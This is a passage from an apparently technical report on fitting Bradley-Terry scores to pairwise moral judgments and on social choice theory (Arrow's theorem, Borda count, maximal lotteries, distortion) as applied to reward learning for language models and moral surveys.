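Now suppose a researcher does ask people to compare A and C, and only 75% choose A, the same share that chose A over B and B over C. If each pair has 100 answers, A has 150 wins, B has 100 and C has 50. The best-fitting scores place A 0.76 above B and B 0.76 above C. They predict 68% for A over B, 68% for B over C and 82% for A over C, so each prediction is off by seven percentage points.

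This can happen even if nobody is inconsistent. Suppose half the population always ranks A above B above C, and the other half has no view and answers at random. Then 75% of answers favor A over B, 75% favor B over C, and 75% favor A over C. The model fits these shares poorly because it treats a mixture of firm and indifferent people as a single population with moderate preferences.

### Linking the options

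When the model holds, unlimited answers determine the differences between scores but not their zero point. Researchers set the zero point by convention, often by making the scores add up to zero.

Even the differences between scores are fixed only if the comparisons link all the options, directly or indirectly. If people compare petty crimes with one another and violent crimes with one another, but never a petty crime with a violent one, we could add 5 to the score of every violent crime without changing any prediction about the pairs people saw. The paired actions in Scruples come close to this case. They form chains and loops, almost certainly more than one, and no comparison connects one chain or loop to another.

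*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) points out that scores also become unstable when comparisons are sparse or poorly connected. If 100 people split about evenly on a pair, the standard error of the score gap is about 0.2. If two options are connected only through a chain of nine such pairs, the standard error of the gap between them is about 0.6, three times what it would be if 100 people compared them directly.

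Many studies calculate an option's score from its features, such as a patient's age and number of dependants. The same option then doesn't have to appear in several pairs, because shared features link the pairs. But the questions must vary the features in enough combinations, and the Moral Machine's dilemmas seldom varied age and the number of characters together.

Pukdee and colleagues measured such links in data for language models. They trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them on pairs from one of these, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback agreed with the test labels 82% of the time, and the model trained on SHP, the dataset with the best links to the test pairs, agreed 78%. Two safety datasets had much weaker links, and their models agreed only 74% and 75%, although they separated responses by larger score gaps than the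 SHP model did. The test labels came from another reward model, so these figures don't measure agreement with people.

### Unanimous answers

If all 100 people say it is better to save five people than to save four of those five, the score gap has no finite best value, because a larger gap always makes the answers more probable. More generally, an option that wins every comparison gets an infinite score.

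*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for the fit to succeed, which Lester Ford proved in 1957. For every way of dividing the options into two groups, some option in each group must have beaten some option in the other. If violent crimes always beat petty ones, the fit fails even when people disagree about the order within each group.

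Researchers deal with this by penalizing large scores or by adding a prior, which is an assumption, made before seeing the answers, about which scores are plausible. One simple prior works like adding imaginary answers to both sides. With one imaginary answer on each side, a count of 100 to 0 becomes 101 to 1, and the gap is 4.6. Half an answer on each side gives 5.3, and a tenth gives 6.9. The order is the same each time, but the size of the gap depends on the researcher's choice, and so does any trade-off rate that uses the gap. This happens on the questions where people agree most.

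### When scores can represent the shares

Scores can reproduce a set of pairwise shares exactly only if the odds multiply along every chain:

$$\frac{p(A,B)}{p(B,A)} \times \frac{p(B,C)}{p(C,B)} = \frac{p(A,C)}{p(C,A)}.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if people favour A over B by 3 to 1 and B over C by 3 to 1, they must favour A over C by 9 to 1. Equivalently, if the three pairs are answered independently, the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A must be as likely as the reverse cycle. If every pair has a share strictly between 0 and 100%, checking this condition for every set of three options is enough to establish whether the model can fit the shares exactly.

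The Bradley-Terry model requires much more than transitivity. It implies strong stochastic transitivity, meaning that if majorities prefer A to B and B to C, the majority for A over C must be at least as large as the larger of those two. Majorities of 75% on all three pairs meet this condition, but no Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce them. Finding no cycles in the data therefore does not show that the model fits.

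Fang and colleagues explain the restriction by counting free numbers. A table of shares for $n$ options has $n(n-1)/2$ of them, while the model has only $n-1$. For Thurstone's 19 offences, the model has to fit 171 shares with 18 numbers. Having fewer numbers allows the model to predict the share for a missing pair, but it is also why the predictions can be wrong.

Pukdee and colleagues offer another way to judge whether the model is suitable. They imagine that each comparison comes from drawing a winner from one distribution of options and, independently, a loser from another. Shares satisfy the condition exactly when they could have been produced this way. They suggest being suspicious when one option in a pair is an edited version of the other, because the winner and loser are then clearly not independent. The Moral Machine's dilemmas about number fit this description, since one group is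 the other plus extra characters. This doesn't prove that the model fails, because scores might still be able to represent the shares.

### How the choice of pairs can change the ranking

When the condition fails, maximizing the likelihood still has a definite result. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited answers, the fit approaches the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true shares, with each pair weighted by how often the researcher asked about it. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of times pair $i,j$ came up, $p_{ij}$ is the true share and $q_{ij}$ is the model's prediction, the fitted scores minimize

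$$\sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\left[p_{ij}\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}} + (1-p_{ij})\ln\frac{1-p_{ij}}{1-q_{ij}}\right].$$

The expression in brackets, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the prediction is right and grows as the prediction gets worse.

To test this, they created two artificial sets of shares with the same closest-fitting scores, only one of which followed the Bradley-Terry model. As the number of answers rose from 128 to 131,072, the estimated scores approached those scores in both sets. The average error in the predicted shares fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points where the model held, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 where it did not. Most of that 6.6-point error would remain even with more answers.

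The weighting matters morally because it can decide which option ranks first. Suppose the true shares for the three programmes are 55% preferring A to B, 90% preferring B to C and 60% preferring A to C. The majority preferences form no cycle, and people with consistent rankings could produce these shares. Majorities prefer A to both B and C.

If a researcher collects 100 answers on each pair, A has 115 wins, B has 135 and C has 50. The model puts B first and predicts that 57% of people prefer B to A, although 55% prefer A to B. B overtakes A because of its large majority over C. Thurstone's scale may have reversed the students' direct judgment about homicide and rape in a similar way.

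Another researcher asks about A and B 500 times and about each of the other pairs 100 times. The shares are the same, but the 55% result for A and B now has more weight in the fit, and the model ranks A first. A and B tie when the researcher asks about them exactly three times as often as about each other pair. The two researchers would report different moral rankings for the same population, and larger samples with the same proportions would only make each more confident.

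If the odds did multiply, asking about one pair more often would make the scores more precise without changing the values they approach. Researchers can rarely be certain that the odds multiply, so they should report how often they asked about each pair and check whether the ranking stays the same when every pair gets equal weight. Equal weights are not neutral either, because in this example they put B above an option that the majority prefers. If the scores are meant for a known set of decisions, there is a case for weighting each pair by how often that decision will arise. A program that chooses each question based on earlier answers, like the one Flanigan and Si simulated, changes the weights without anyone deciding to change them.

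### How a cycle disappears

Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. With 100 answers on each pair, each option wins 60 comparisons against one opponent and 40 against the other. All three have 100 wins out of 200, so the Bradley-Terry model gives them equal scores and predicts an even split on every pair.

The scores would be the same if the cycle ran the other way, if everyone chose by tossing a coin, or if the majorities were 95% instead of 60%. People have a preference about every pair, but someone who saw only the scores might conclude that they have none.

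The result can be more misleading if some pairs get more answers than others. With 500 answers comparing A and B and 100 for each of the other pairs, the model ranks A first, C second and B last. If the pair with 500 answers is B and C instead, it ranks B first, A second and C last. The shares are symmetrical, so people's views favour neither ranking, and both result entirely from how many answers were collected for each pair.

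### Measuring what the scores leave out

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, provide a way to measure the loss. They divide pairwise preferences into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part that they can't. Let $Y_{ij}$ be the log-odds of choosing $i$ over $j$. Then

$$Y_{ij} = (s_i - s_j) + R_{ij},$$

where the remainders $R_{ij}$ for each option add up to zero across its opponents. If every pair has been compared and has equal weight, an option's score is the sum of its log-odds against the others divided by the number of options, a relative of the Borda count. The remainder is whatever is left over.

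For three options, we can find the remainder by adding the log-odds around the loop, $Y_{AB} + Y_{BC} + Y_{CA}$. If scores fit the log-odds exactly, the total is zero because the differences between scores cancel. Otherwise, the remainder on each side of the loop is a third of the total. To measure how much the scores miss, we can divide the sum of the squared remainders by the sum of the squared log-odds.

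| A over B | B over C | A over C | Total around the loop | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 90% | 0 | 0% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 1.10 | 11% |
| 55% | 90% | 60% | 1.99 | 26% |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | 1.22 | 100% |

Only the bottom row contains a majority cycle, so the "cyclic part" includes any failure of the odds to multiply, including one caused by mixing people who have firm views with people who are indifferent. A value of 11% does not mean that 11% of people or judgments are intransitive.

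Jiang and colleagues call the size of the remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. They distinguish inconsistencies around triangles from those that appear only around longer loops. Mostly triangular inconsistency suggests that the order of closely ranked options is unreliable but the order of distant ones can be trusted. In their example, people's preferences might form a loop among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while almost everyone prefers the second group to the first. Similarly, a survey might support ranking violent crimes above petty ones without supporting any order among the petty ones.

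Checking triangles can miss cycles when many pairs have not been compared. If six options are compared only in a ring, there are no triangles to check, but each option may still be preferred to the next, all the way around.

Chance also produces a remainder. In the 60% cycle with 100 answers per pair, the total around the loop has a standard error of about 0.35, so a total of 1.22 is hard to attribute to chance. With 20 answers per pair, the standard error is about 0.8, and the same total is only weak evidence of a real cycle. The log-odds, like the scores, become infinite when answers are unanimous. Jiang and colleagues' method also works with the share for one option minus the share for the other, which stays finite.

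The scores from this method can differ from the Bradley-Terry scores because it fits log-odds by least squares, whereas the likelihood compares probabilities. For the shares in the third row, both methods put B above A, but the gap is 0.46 with least squares and 0.29 with maximum likelihood. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) explains that when questions have two possible answers, even a perfectly balanced survey does not guarantee that the Bradley-Terry fit will recover the score part cleanly. Trade-off rates may therefore depend on the fitting method as well as on the choice of pairs.

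### Models that keep the cycles

Some recent models represent cycles instead of averaging them away. The general preference model of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, gives each option a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version there are two numbers, $v_i = (a_i, b_i)$, and the log-odds of choosing $i$ over $j$ are

$$a_i b_j - b_i a_j.$$

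We can picture each option as an arrow from the centre of a clock. An option beats any other whose arrow is less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. Three arrows of equal length, spaced a third of a turn apart, can therefore form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case in which every option has the same second number, so the formula reduces to a difference between scores.

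With enough numbers per option, the model can reproduce any table of log-odds. Zhang and colleagues report that it was nearly perfectly accurate on cyclic preferences they built for the test, while a Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing. The more flexible model is also quick to use, because it processes each option once rather than every pair.

Two numbers per option cannot represent an option that beats every member of a cycle. Suppose a new Programme D is better than A, B and C, which form a cycle. The arrows for A, B and C would all have to lie in the half-turn on one side of D's, but arrows within a half-turn have a definite order and so cannot form a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that longer lists of numbers can represent some of these cases, but that for any fixed length there is a cycle that cannot be represented together with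 an option that beats all its members. The paper's hybrid model adds an ordinary score to the cyclic formula, so D can have a score high enough to beat the others, however they compare with each other.

On artificial data with one dominant option and three others that beat each other in a cycle, the hybrid and a general preference model with four numbers per option first learned that the dominant option wins, which brought their accuracy to about 75%, and then learned the cycle. The hybrid completed the first stage sooner and ended up more accurate. A general preference model with two numbers per option never learned the cycle.

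The gains on ordinary language model data are small. Huang and colleagues used two underlying language models to compare the three approaches on RewardBench 2, a test of whether reward models pick out good responses.

| Underlying model | Bradley-Terry | Best general preference model | Best hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

These differences are about as large as the effects of minor design choices. For example, removing one constraint from a larger version of the Llama hybrid raised its score from 70.7% to 71.3%. The test also covers subjects such as mathematics and factual accuracy, where we would expect few cycles, so we can infer little from it about how much these models would gain on moral questions.

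The split between scores and cycles is clean only if the numbers in the cyclic part average to zero. Huang and colleagues found that they did not in a trained hybrid, which suggests that the cyclic part had absorbed some of the ranking. The size of the cyclic part is therefore not a reliable measure of how cyclical people's preferences are.

The Bradley-Terry model can predict the share choosing A over C from the shares for the other two pairs, because under the model those two shares determine the third. A model flexible enough to fit any table of shares can't predict a missing share without a further assumption, such as one based on similarities between the options' descriptions.

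Most importantly, these models no longer give a ranking. Cycles "rule out any scalar utility" (*General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), so choosing among the options requires another goal. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) describe the usual replacement, a Nash equilibrium, which here is a lottery over the options that no single option or other lottery would beat more than half the time. If one option beats all the others, the lottery always picks it. For the 60% cycle, it picks each programme a third of the time.

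The lottery's probabilities do not work like scores, because the option with the most wins may not be the most likely choice. Suppose 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 90% prefer C to A. C has the most wins overall, but the equilibrium picks B two thirds of the time and A and C one sixth each. C's advantage comes from beating A, so the equilibrium gives A a low probability to limit that advantage, which leaves B as the most likely choice. An agency that makes the same decision every week could follow such a lottery, but a single draw would be harder to justify to the patients who lost it. The lottery also does not provide a trade-off rate or show that one programme is better than the rest.

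Okahara and colleagues' model preserves more of a ranking's usefulness. It includes scores, a cyclic part and known features of each pair, and assumes that the cyclic part is close to zero unless there is evidence otherwise in the answers. Pair features could be used to test an explanation for a cycle. In the health-care experiment, for instance, a feature could favour the larger group when the two gains look similar and have no effect on other pairs. If this feature accounted for most of the cyclic part, that would support the similarity heuristic.

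Their method can sort options into blocks and rank only the blocks, or list only the pairwise preferences that the data support, with a limit on the expected proportion of errors. It does not have to put every option in a single order. They tested it on simulations and on records of dominance among animals, not on moral judgments. With 100 answers on each pair and shares of 55%, 90% and 60%, it might put A and B together above C. An agency choosing between A and B would then know that it needed more evidence, which a Bradley-Terry ranking with B on top would not show.

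## Combining many people's judgments into one ranking: results from social choice

Moral surveys usually pool answers from many people and fit one set of scores to all of them. The fitting procedure then works as a voting rule, because it determines whose view prevails when people disagree. Social choice theory studies rules for turning many people's preferences into one decision, and its results show what such rules can achieve.

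### A majority favourite that finishes second

Suppose 55% of people rank A over B over C, the other 45% rank B over C over A, and everyone answers without noise. For each option, the table gives the share of people who prefer it to each rival and the sum of those shares, which is the average number of rivals people rank below it.

| Option | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
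| A | – | 55% | 55% | 1.10 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 1.45 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.45 |

A is the majority (or Condorcet) winner because it beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. But B has a higher average win rate because everyone prefers B to C. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of answers on each pair therefore ranks B first, and it predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A when only 45% do.

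If the researcher leaves C out of the survey, A beats B by 55 to 45 and comes first, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that some trouble of this kind is unavoidable. He considered rules that take everyone's ranking of three or more options and return a ranking for the group, and he asked for four things:

- **Any opinions allowed.** The rule returns a transitive ranking whatever combination of rankings people hold.
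- **Unanimity.** If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group. Economists call this Pareto optimality or Pareto efficiency.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two.
- **No dictator.** There is no single person whose ranking the group always follows, whatever everyone else thinks.

No rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting on each pair fails the first, because majorities can form a cycle even when every individual is consistent. Score fitting always produces an order but fails the third. Suppose the 45% come to think that A is better than C, so that they now rank B over A over C. A's average rises to 1.55 wins while B's stays at 1.45, so A moves into first place even though everyone still orders A and B as before.

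Hao and Lewis tested a condition with the same name in their decoy experiments, but they looked for individuals whose choices shifted when a third option appeared. In the 55/45 example, the group's order shifts even though every individual's preferences stay the same.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem and Amartya Sen's theorem about personal rights to the training of language models. Sen showed that if at least two people each have the final say over some pair of options, perhaps because the choice concerns only that person, no rule can always respect both those rights and unanimous preferences. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) warns that differences between elections and preference learning affect how such theorems apply. For example, a voter in Arrow's setting ranks every option, while a survey respondent judges only a few pairs. Researchers in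 preference learning also want scores for options that nobody has seen.

### Why fitted scores follow the Borda count

The Borda count is a voting rule in which each person gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. The average wins in the table are therefore Borda scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a Bradley-Terry model ranks options by Borda score if it has unlimited answers and the researcher draws pairs uniformly at random. This is because the best-fitting scores make each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins, and a higher score always predicts more wins.

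Their result covers what they call hidden context, meaning any influence on the answers that is missing from the model's input. Examples include the respondent's identity and the standard the respondent used, such as helpfulness or harmlessness.

The Borda count replaces the value a person puts on an option with the option's percentile in that person's ranking, so it loses information about the strength of their preferences. A person's first choice gets the same score whether they find it slightly or vastly better than the rest.

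A test of the theory used artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was always worth its own number. An option above 0.8 was worth twice its number half of the time and nothing otherwise, so its average value was also its own number. Options close to 1 therefore had the highest average value. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count instead of the averages. The Borda count favours options just below 0.8, because options above 0.8 lose nearly every comparison half of the time.

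Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the link to Borda also gives people a reason to lie. Suppose the 45% actually rank B over A over C. If they answer honestly, A wins by 1.55 to 1.45. If they all claim to prefer C to A, the data look like the original example and B wins. The 55% could respond by claiming to prefer C to B, and A would win again.

### Should A or B win?

The simplest argument for A is that most people prefer it to B, and an agency choosing between the two has no obvious reason to care what anyone thinks of C. The argument is stronger if C is a worse version of B, for example if B cures fifty people of chronic pain and C cures only forty of them. Everyone would rank C below B, and those who prefer B to A may well prefer C to A too. Someone could then make B win just by adding C to the survey. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this sensitivity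 to similar options, or clones, among the known weaknesses of the Borda count.

The argument for B is that it is a better compromise. Nobody ranks B last, while 45% rank A last. If the 55% only slightly prefer A and the 45% strongly object to it, A seems a poor choice for the group. But we can't determine from the rankings how strong these preferences are. The table below shows two cases that produce the same answers, with each person valuing the options from 0 to 1.

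| | Values of the 55% | Values of the 45% | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: A | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Case 1: B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Case 1: C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| Case 2: A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.91 |
| Case 2: B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Case 2: C | 0 | 0.9 | 0.41 |

B has the higher average in the first case and A in the second. In the second case, the majority's order and the order by average value are both A over B over C, yet the Bradley-Terry model still puts B first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist. They also show that the model does rank options by average value if, roughly, people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. That is a strong assumption for moral questions, where some options divide people much more than others.

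Neither the Borda count nor majority voting protects a minority with a great deal at stake. In an example from the same paper, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants and asks its users, most of them well off, whether they want to read about a grant for low-income students. Most would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to leave out the grant. The majority gains only a little from this, while the poorer students lose a lot. Switching rules would not help, because the two always give the same result when there are only two options.

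The case for the Borda count therefore depends largely on whether a gap in rank is evidence of how strongly someone prefers one option to another. If the researcher has drawn many options from the range of cases the rule will face, someone who ranks A far below B probably thinks it much worse, and the Borda count uses that information. If the only option between them is C, a near-copy of B, the gap is almost no evidence of strength, and it is hard to justify letting C's presence affect how A and B are ranked. Whether strong preferences should count for more is also a moral question. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

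### Four tests for score fitting

*Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) tests score fitting against four conditions, or axioms. Thurstone's model, the Bradley-Terry model and many related models all satisfy two of the axioms and fail the other two.

The first property is a version of unanimity. If A beats B more often than it loses, and also does better than B against every other option, the model must not give A a lower score. The second is monotonicity, which means that an extra answer favouring A over B never lowers A or raises B relative to any other option. This was the hardest of the results to prove, because one new answer shifts all the scores at once. Monotonicity does not remove the incentive to lie, because a supporter of B can still push A down by falsely claiming to prefer C to A.

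The models fail pairwise majority consistency, which requires the scores to follow the majority's order whenever the pairwise majorities form a consistent ranking. The 55/45 example is one such failure. In the paper's own example, A beats each rival by 3 answers to 2, but B's score overtakes A's once B beats C by about 4 answers to 1.

When shares were drawn at random from all the possibilities in which majorities rank A over B over C, the Bradley-Terry model contradicted the majority order in 16.6% of draws. The exact figure is one in six when every pair gets the same number of answers. A short calculation shows that half of these failures put the wrong option first, while the other half only swap second and third place. Real surveys are not random draws, so the rate for moral questions could be much higher or lower.

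The fourth condition, separability, requires that if two datasets each give A a higher score than C, the combined dataset does too. Suppose that in each of two surveys A beats C by 6 to 4. The first survey also finds that C beats B by 100 to 1, and the second that B beats A by 100 to 1. Each survey alone puts A above C, but together they put C first and A last. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia consider this sensible, because the two surveys together provide strong evidence for C over B and B over A. The reversal can still mislead anyone who takes agreement between two surveys as confirmation. Under the Bradley-Terry model, researchers can prevent it by collecting the same number of answers for every pair in a survey, because the ranking then follows each option's total wins, which add up across surveys.

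### How scores built from features can override everyone

The unanimity result assumes that the model can give each option any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the model instead computes scores from features, as in the kidney study, the fitted scores can contradict a unanimous judgment, even if every pair received the same number of answers.

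An invented example about sentencing policies makes the counterexample easier to follow. Each policy has a level of punishment and of victim support, both measured from some baseline. Suppose 60% of the population wants more of both and weights them equally, while the other 40% wants less punishment and ignores victim support.

| Policy | Punishment | Victim support | Rank for the 60% | Rank for the 40% |
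|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | First | Third |
| B | 1 | 1 | Second | Second |
| C | 0 | 0 | Third | First |

The groups rank A, B and C in opposite orders, so each pair splits 60–40. The best-fitting scores space A, B and C equally, which here requires a positive weight on punishment and zero weight on victim support.

Adding a near-copy of each policy hardly changes the fit. The near-copy of C has 0.01 less punishment and 0.02 more victim support. Everyone prefers it to C, because the 60% like the extra support more than they mind the lighter punishment, and the 40% like the lighter punishment. But the fitted score counts only punishment, so it ranks C above its near-copy. A researcher would also report that victim support does not matter to this population, although most people in it value support as much as punishment.

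Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to the limited size of the weights. When people disagree, large weights lead to heavily penalized errors, so fitting keeps the weights small. It sets them mainly to match the comparisons that affect the fit most, which are the frequent ones and those between very different options, so a unanimous judgment about two similar options has little influence.

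More flexible scores do not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity and majority consistency can both fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, and that unanimity can fail for small neural networks with one hidden layer. Each counterexample is built for a model of a given size, so these results do not show how often the much larger networks in real reward models fail in these ways. The choice of which pairs to ask about can help. Hollender and Kraiczy also prove that linear scores respect unanimity in an idealised setting where the differences between paired options are equal in size and spread evenly across all directions, though majority consistency can still fail there.

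A large crowd is rarely unanimous about any pair, so a rule that can violate unanimity will seldom do so. Hollender and Kraiczy are more concerned with systems that treat a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, as the voters. In these systems, a violation means that the system prefers a response that is worse by every principle.

Ge and colleagues offer a rule called Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, which satisfies both conditions. An option's Copeland score is the number of rivals it beats by majority. The rule considers only rankings that some set of feature weights can produce and that agree with every unanimous judgment. Starting from the top, it fills each place with the option that has the highest Copeland score among those these rankings still allow there. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a more practical algorithm,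 which violated the two conditions less often than a linear Bradley-Terry model on artificial and real data. This algorithm can also handle majority cycles and people who compared only some pairs, but making it efficient for large numbers of options is still an open problem.

### When reward learning does respect majorities

If the shares of people who prefer one option to another fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, scores and majorities don't conflict. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that the option with the highest score is then the majority winner.

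A second condition, on data collection, is that each comparison gets a label from only one evaluator. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a result by Xiao and colleagues that, under this condition, reward learning follows majority preferences and picks the majority winner. The condition is common in language model training, where developers often prefer labelling new pairs to relabelling old ones.

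When every pair of options has one label, this works because an option that wins all its comparisons has the most wins and so gets the highest score. But the "majority" on each pair is then one person. In the 55/45 example, suppose a different random person labels each pair. B always beats C. There is a 45% chance that B also beats A and comes first, a 30% chance that A wins both its comparisons and comes first, and a 25% chance of a cycle. The model follows the labels, but B comes first more often than A, even though most of the population prefers A.

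### Lotteries

Some rules avoid Arrow's theorem by returning a lottery over the options instead of a ranking. Raheja and Pochhi's Nash equilibrium, a lottery that no option beats more than half the time, is the same as an older voting rule called maximal lotteries. To find it, let $M_{xy}$ be the share of people who prefer $x$ to $y$ minus the share who prefer $y$ to $x$. A maximal lottery gives each option $x$ a probability $\pi_x$ such that, for every option $y$,

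$$\sum_x \pi_x M_{xy} \ge 0.$$

In the 55/45 example, the only maximal lottery chooses A with certainty, whether or not C is on the list. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example in which five people choose a colour, and adding green makes red overtake blue under the Borda count. The paper recommends maximal lotteries for training language models and reports that they are the only rule that satisfies versions of Arrow's main conditions adapted to lotteries.

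The maximal lottery also handles cycles that contain clones. In the earlier cycle, 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. If we add a copy of C that does equally well against A and B, the Borda count breaks the three-way tie in B's favor, because B now beats two options. The maximal lottery still gives A and B a one-third chance each and splits C's third between C and its copy.

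If 51% of people prefer one option to all the others, the rule always chooses that option, so it does not share power with the minority. The rule randomizes only when there is no majority winner or when options tie.

### Distortion

One can also judge a rule by how much value people might lose under it. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this by distortion, the ratio of the best option's average value to the average value of the option the rule chooses, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 3 means that the rule always achieves at least a third of the best average.

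In their model, each person values every option between 0 and 1 and answers with some noise. The chance that a person with values $u$ chooses $x$ over $y$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(u(x)-u(y))}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means less noise. With $\beta = 5$, someone chooses an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 more than 99% of the time, but chooses correctly only 73% of the time when the values differ by 0.2.

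Even unlimited answers do not bring the distortion down to 1. Suppose $\beta = 5$ and 20% of people value option A at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. When A is compared with another option, the minority nearly always chooses A, while the majority chooses the other option only 62% of the time because its preference is weak. As a result, every pair splits 50–50. If each person answers one question, no rule can tell A apart from the other options, even though A has an average value of 0.20 and the others only 0.08.

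By making the majority's preference weaker still, Gölz and colleagues prove that when there are many options and each person answers once, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

$$D = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

| Rule | Worst-case distortion | With β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule, one answer per person | At least $D$ | At least 2.5 |
| Maximal lotteries | $D$ | 2.5 |
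| Borda count, and so Bradley-Terry scores | More than $D$, at most $D^2$ | Between 2.5 and 6.4 |

When $\beta$ is large, the Borda count's distortion is at least about twice that of maximal lotteries. Less noise makes the worst case worse for every rule, because noisy answers carry information about how strong people's preferences are. If people with weak preferences often choose the other option, their side wins by less, but when everyone answers decisively, weak and strong preferences produce the same answers.

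The gap between the rules is wider in language model training, where developers keep the new model close to the original one. Under that restriction, the distortion of reward learning can grow exponentially with $\beta$, while the lottery method keeps the same bound. In the example behind this result, most comparisons involve an option that the restricted model can hardly ever produce. The scores fit those comparisons well but rank the two usable options in the wrong order.

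Distortion is a worst-case measure, so a rule with a better bound can still do worse in a given population. In the first case in the earlier table, maximal lotteries choose A, with an average value of 0.55, while the Borda count chooses B, with an average of 0.95. Distortion also has a different meaning in moral surveys. A value of 1 can represent how much people will enjoy a film they choose, but when they decide which stranger should get a kidney, it represents how strongly they hold their opinion, so a high average does not measure whether the patients are better off.

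### Combining trade-off rates

An agency may want a group's trade-off rates as well as its ranking. Conitzer's *Social Choice for Moral AI* shows that the obvious method, taking the median person's rate for each pair of goods, can produce rates that contradict each other. In its example, three people judge how many gallons of petrol do as much harm as one bag of landfill trash, and how many square metres of cleared forest do as much harm as one gallon of petrol and as one bag of trash.

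| | Gallons per bag | Forest per gallon | Forest per bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 300 | 300 |
| Person 3 | 3 | 200 | 600 |
| Median | 2 | 200 | 300 |

Each person's first two rates multiply to give the third, but the group's medians do not. The median direct rate values a bag of trash at 300 square metres of forest, while converting through petrol gives 2 times 200, or 400.

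One remedy is to choose the consistent rates closest to everyone's answers. If closeness is measured by the ordinary difference between rates, the result can change when forest is measured in square centimetres. Conitzer and his collaborators use differences between logarithms instead, which gives rates of 2, 200 and 400 here. They prove that, among a family of rules that agree with the median when there are only two goods, this rule is essentially the only one that does not depend on the units.

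### Letting models of people vote

Researchers can also fit a separate model to each person and let the models vote on new cases. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, did this with 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 users of the Moral Machine. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect comparisons from each user.
2. Fit a version of Thurstone's model to each user's answers, with a weight for each of 23 features, such as the number of pregnant women in a group or whether its members are crossing legally.
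3. Average the weights of all the users to get one summary model.
4. When a dilemma arises, choose the option with the highest score in the summary model.

"A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making" proposes its system only for cases in which a self-driving car cannot avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it. The system averages the weights of the individual voters' models in advance because a car could not consult 1.3 million models in a split second.

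The fourth step provably doesn't need an actual vote. Once a single Thurstone model represents the population, the Borda count and most other standard voting rules all choose the option with the highest score, and removing some options doesn't change the order of the rest. The 55/45 problem cannot arise at this stage because the averaging has already settled the disagreements between people. The decision to average therefore matters a great deal.

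The researchers tested the second step on artificial voters with ten features. The learned models produced the same winner as the true ones 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4% of the time with 100. The Moral Machine users made only 14 comparisons each on average, and each user's model has 23 weights, so many of the individual models must be poor. Errors may partly cancel in an average over a million people, but the researchers could not check this because nobody knows how the real users would have voted on new dilemmas.

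They were able to test the third step by comparing the summary model's choice, on 3,000 dilemmas, with the winner of a Borda count among rankings sampled from the individual models. The two agreed 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. These figures show that averaging closely approximates a vote among the models, but they do not measure how well the system predicts people's judgments.

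### What averaging does to a minority

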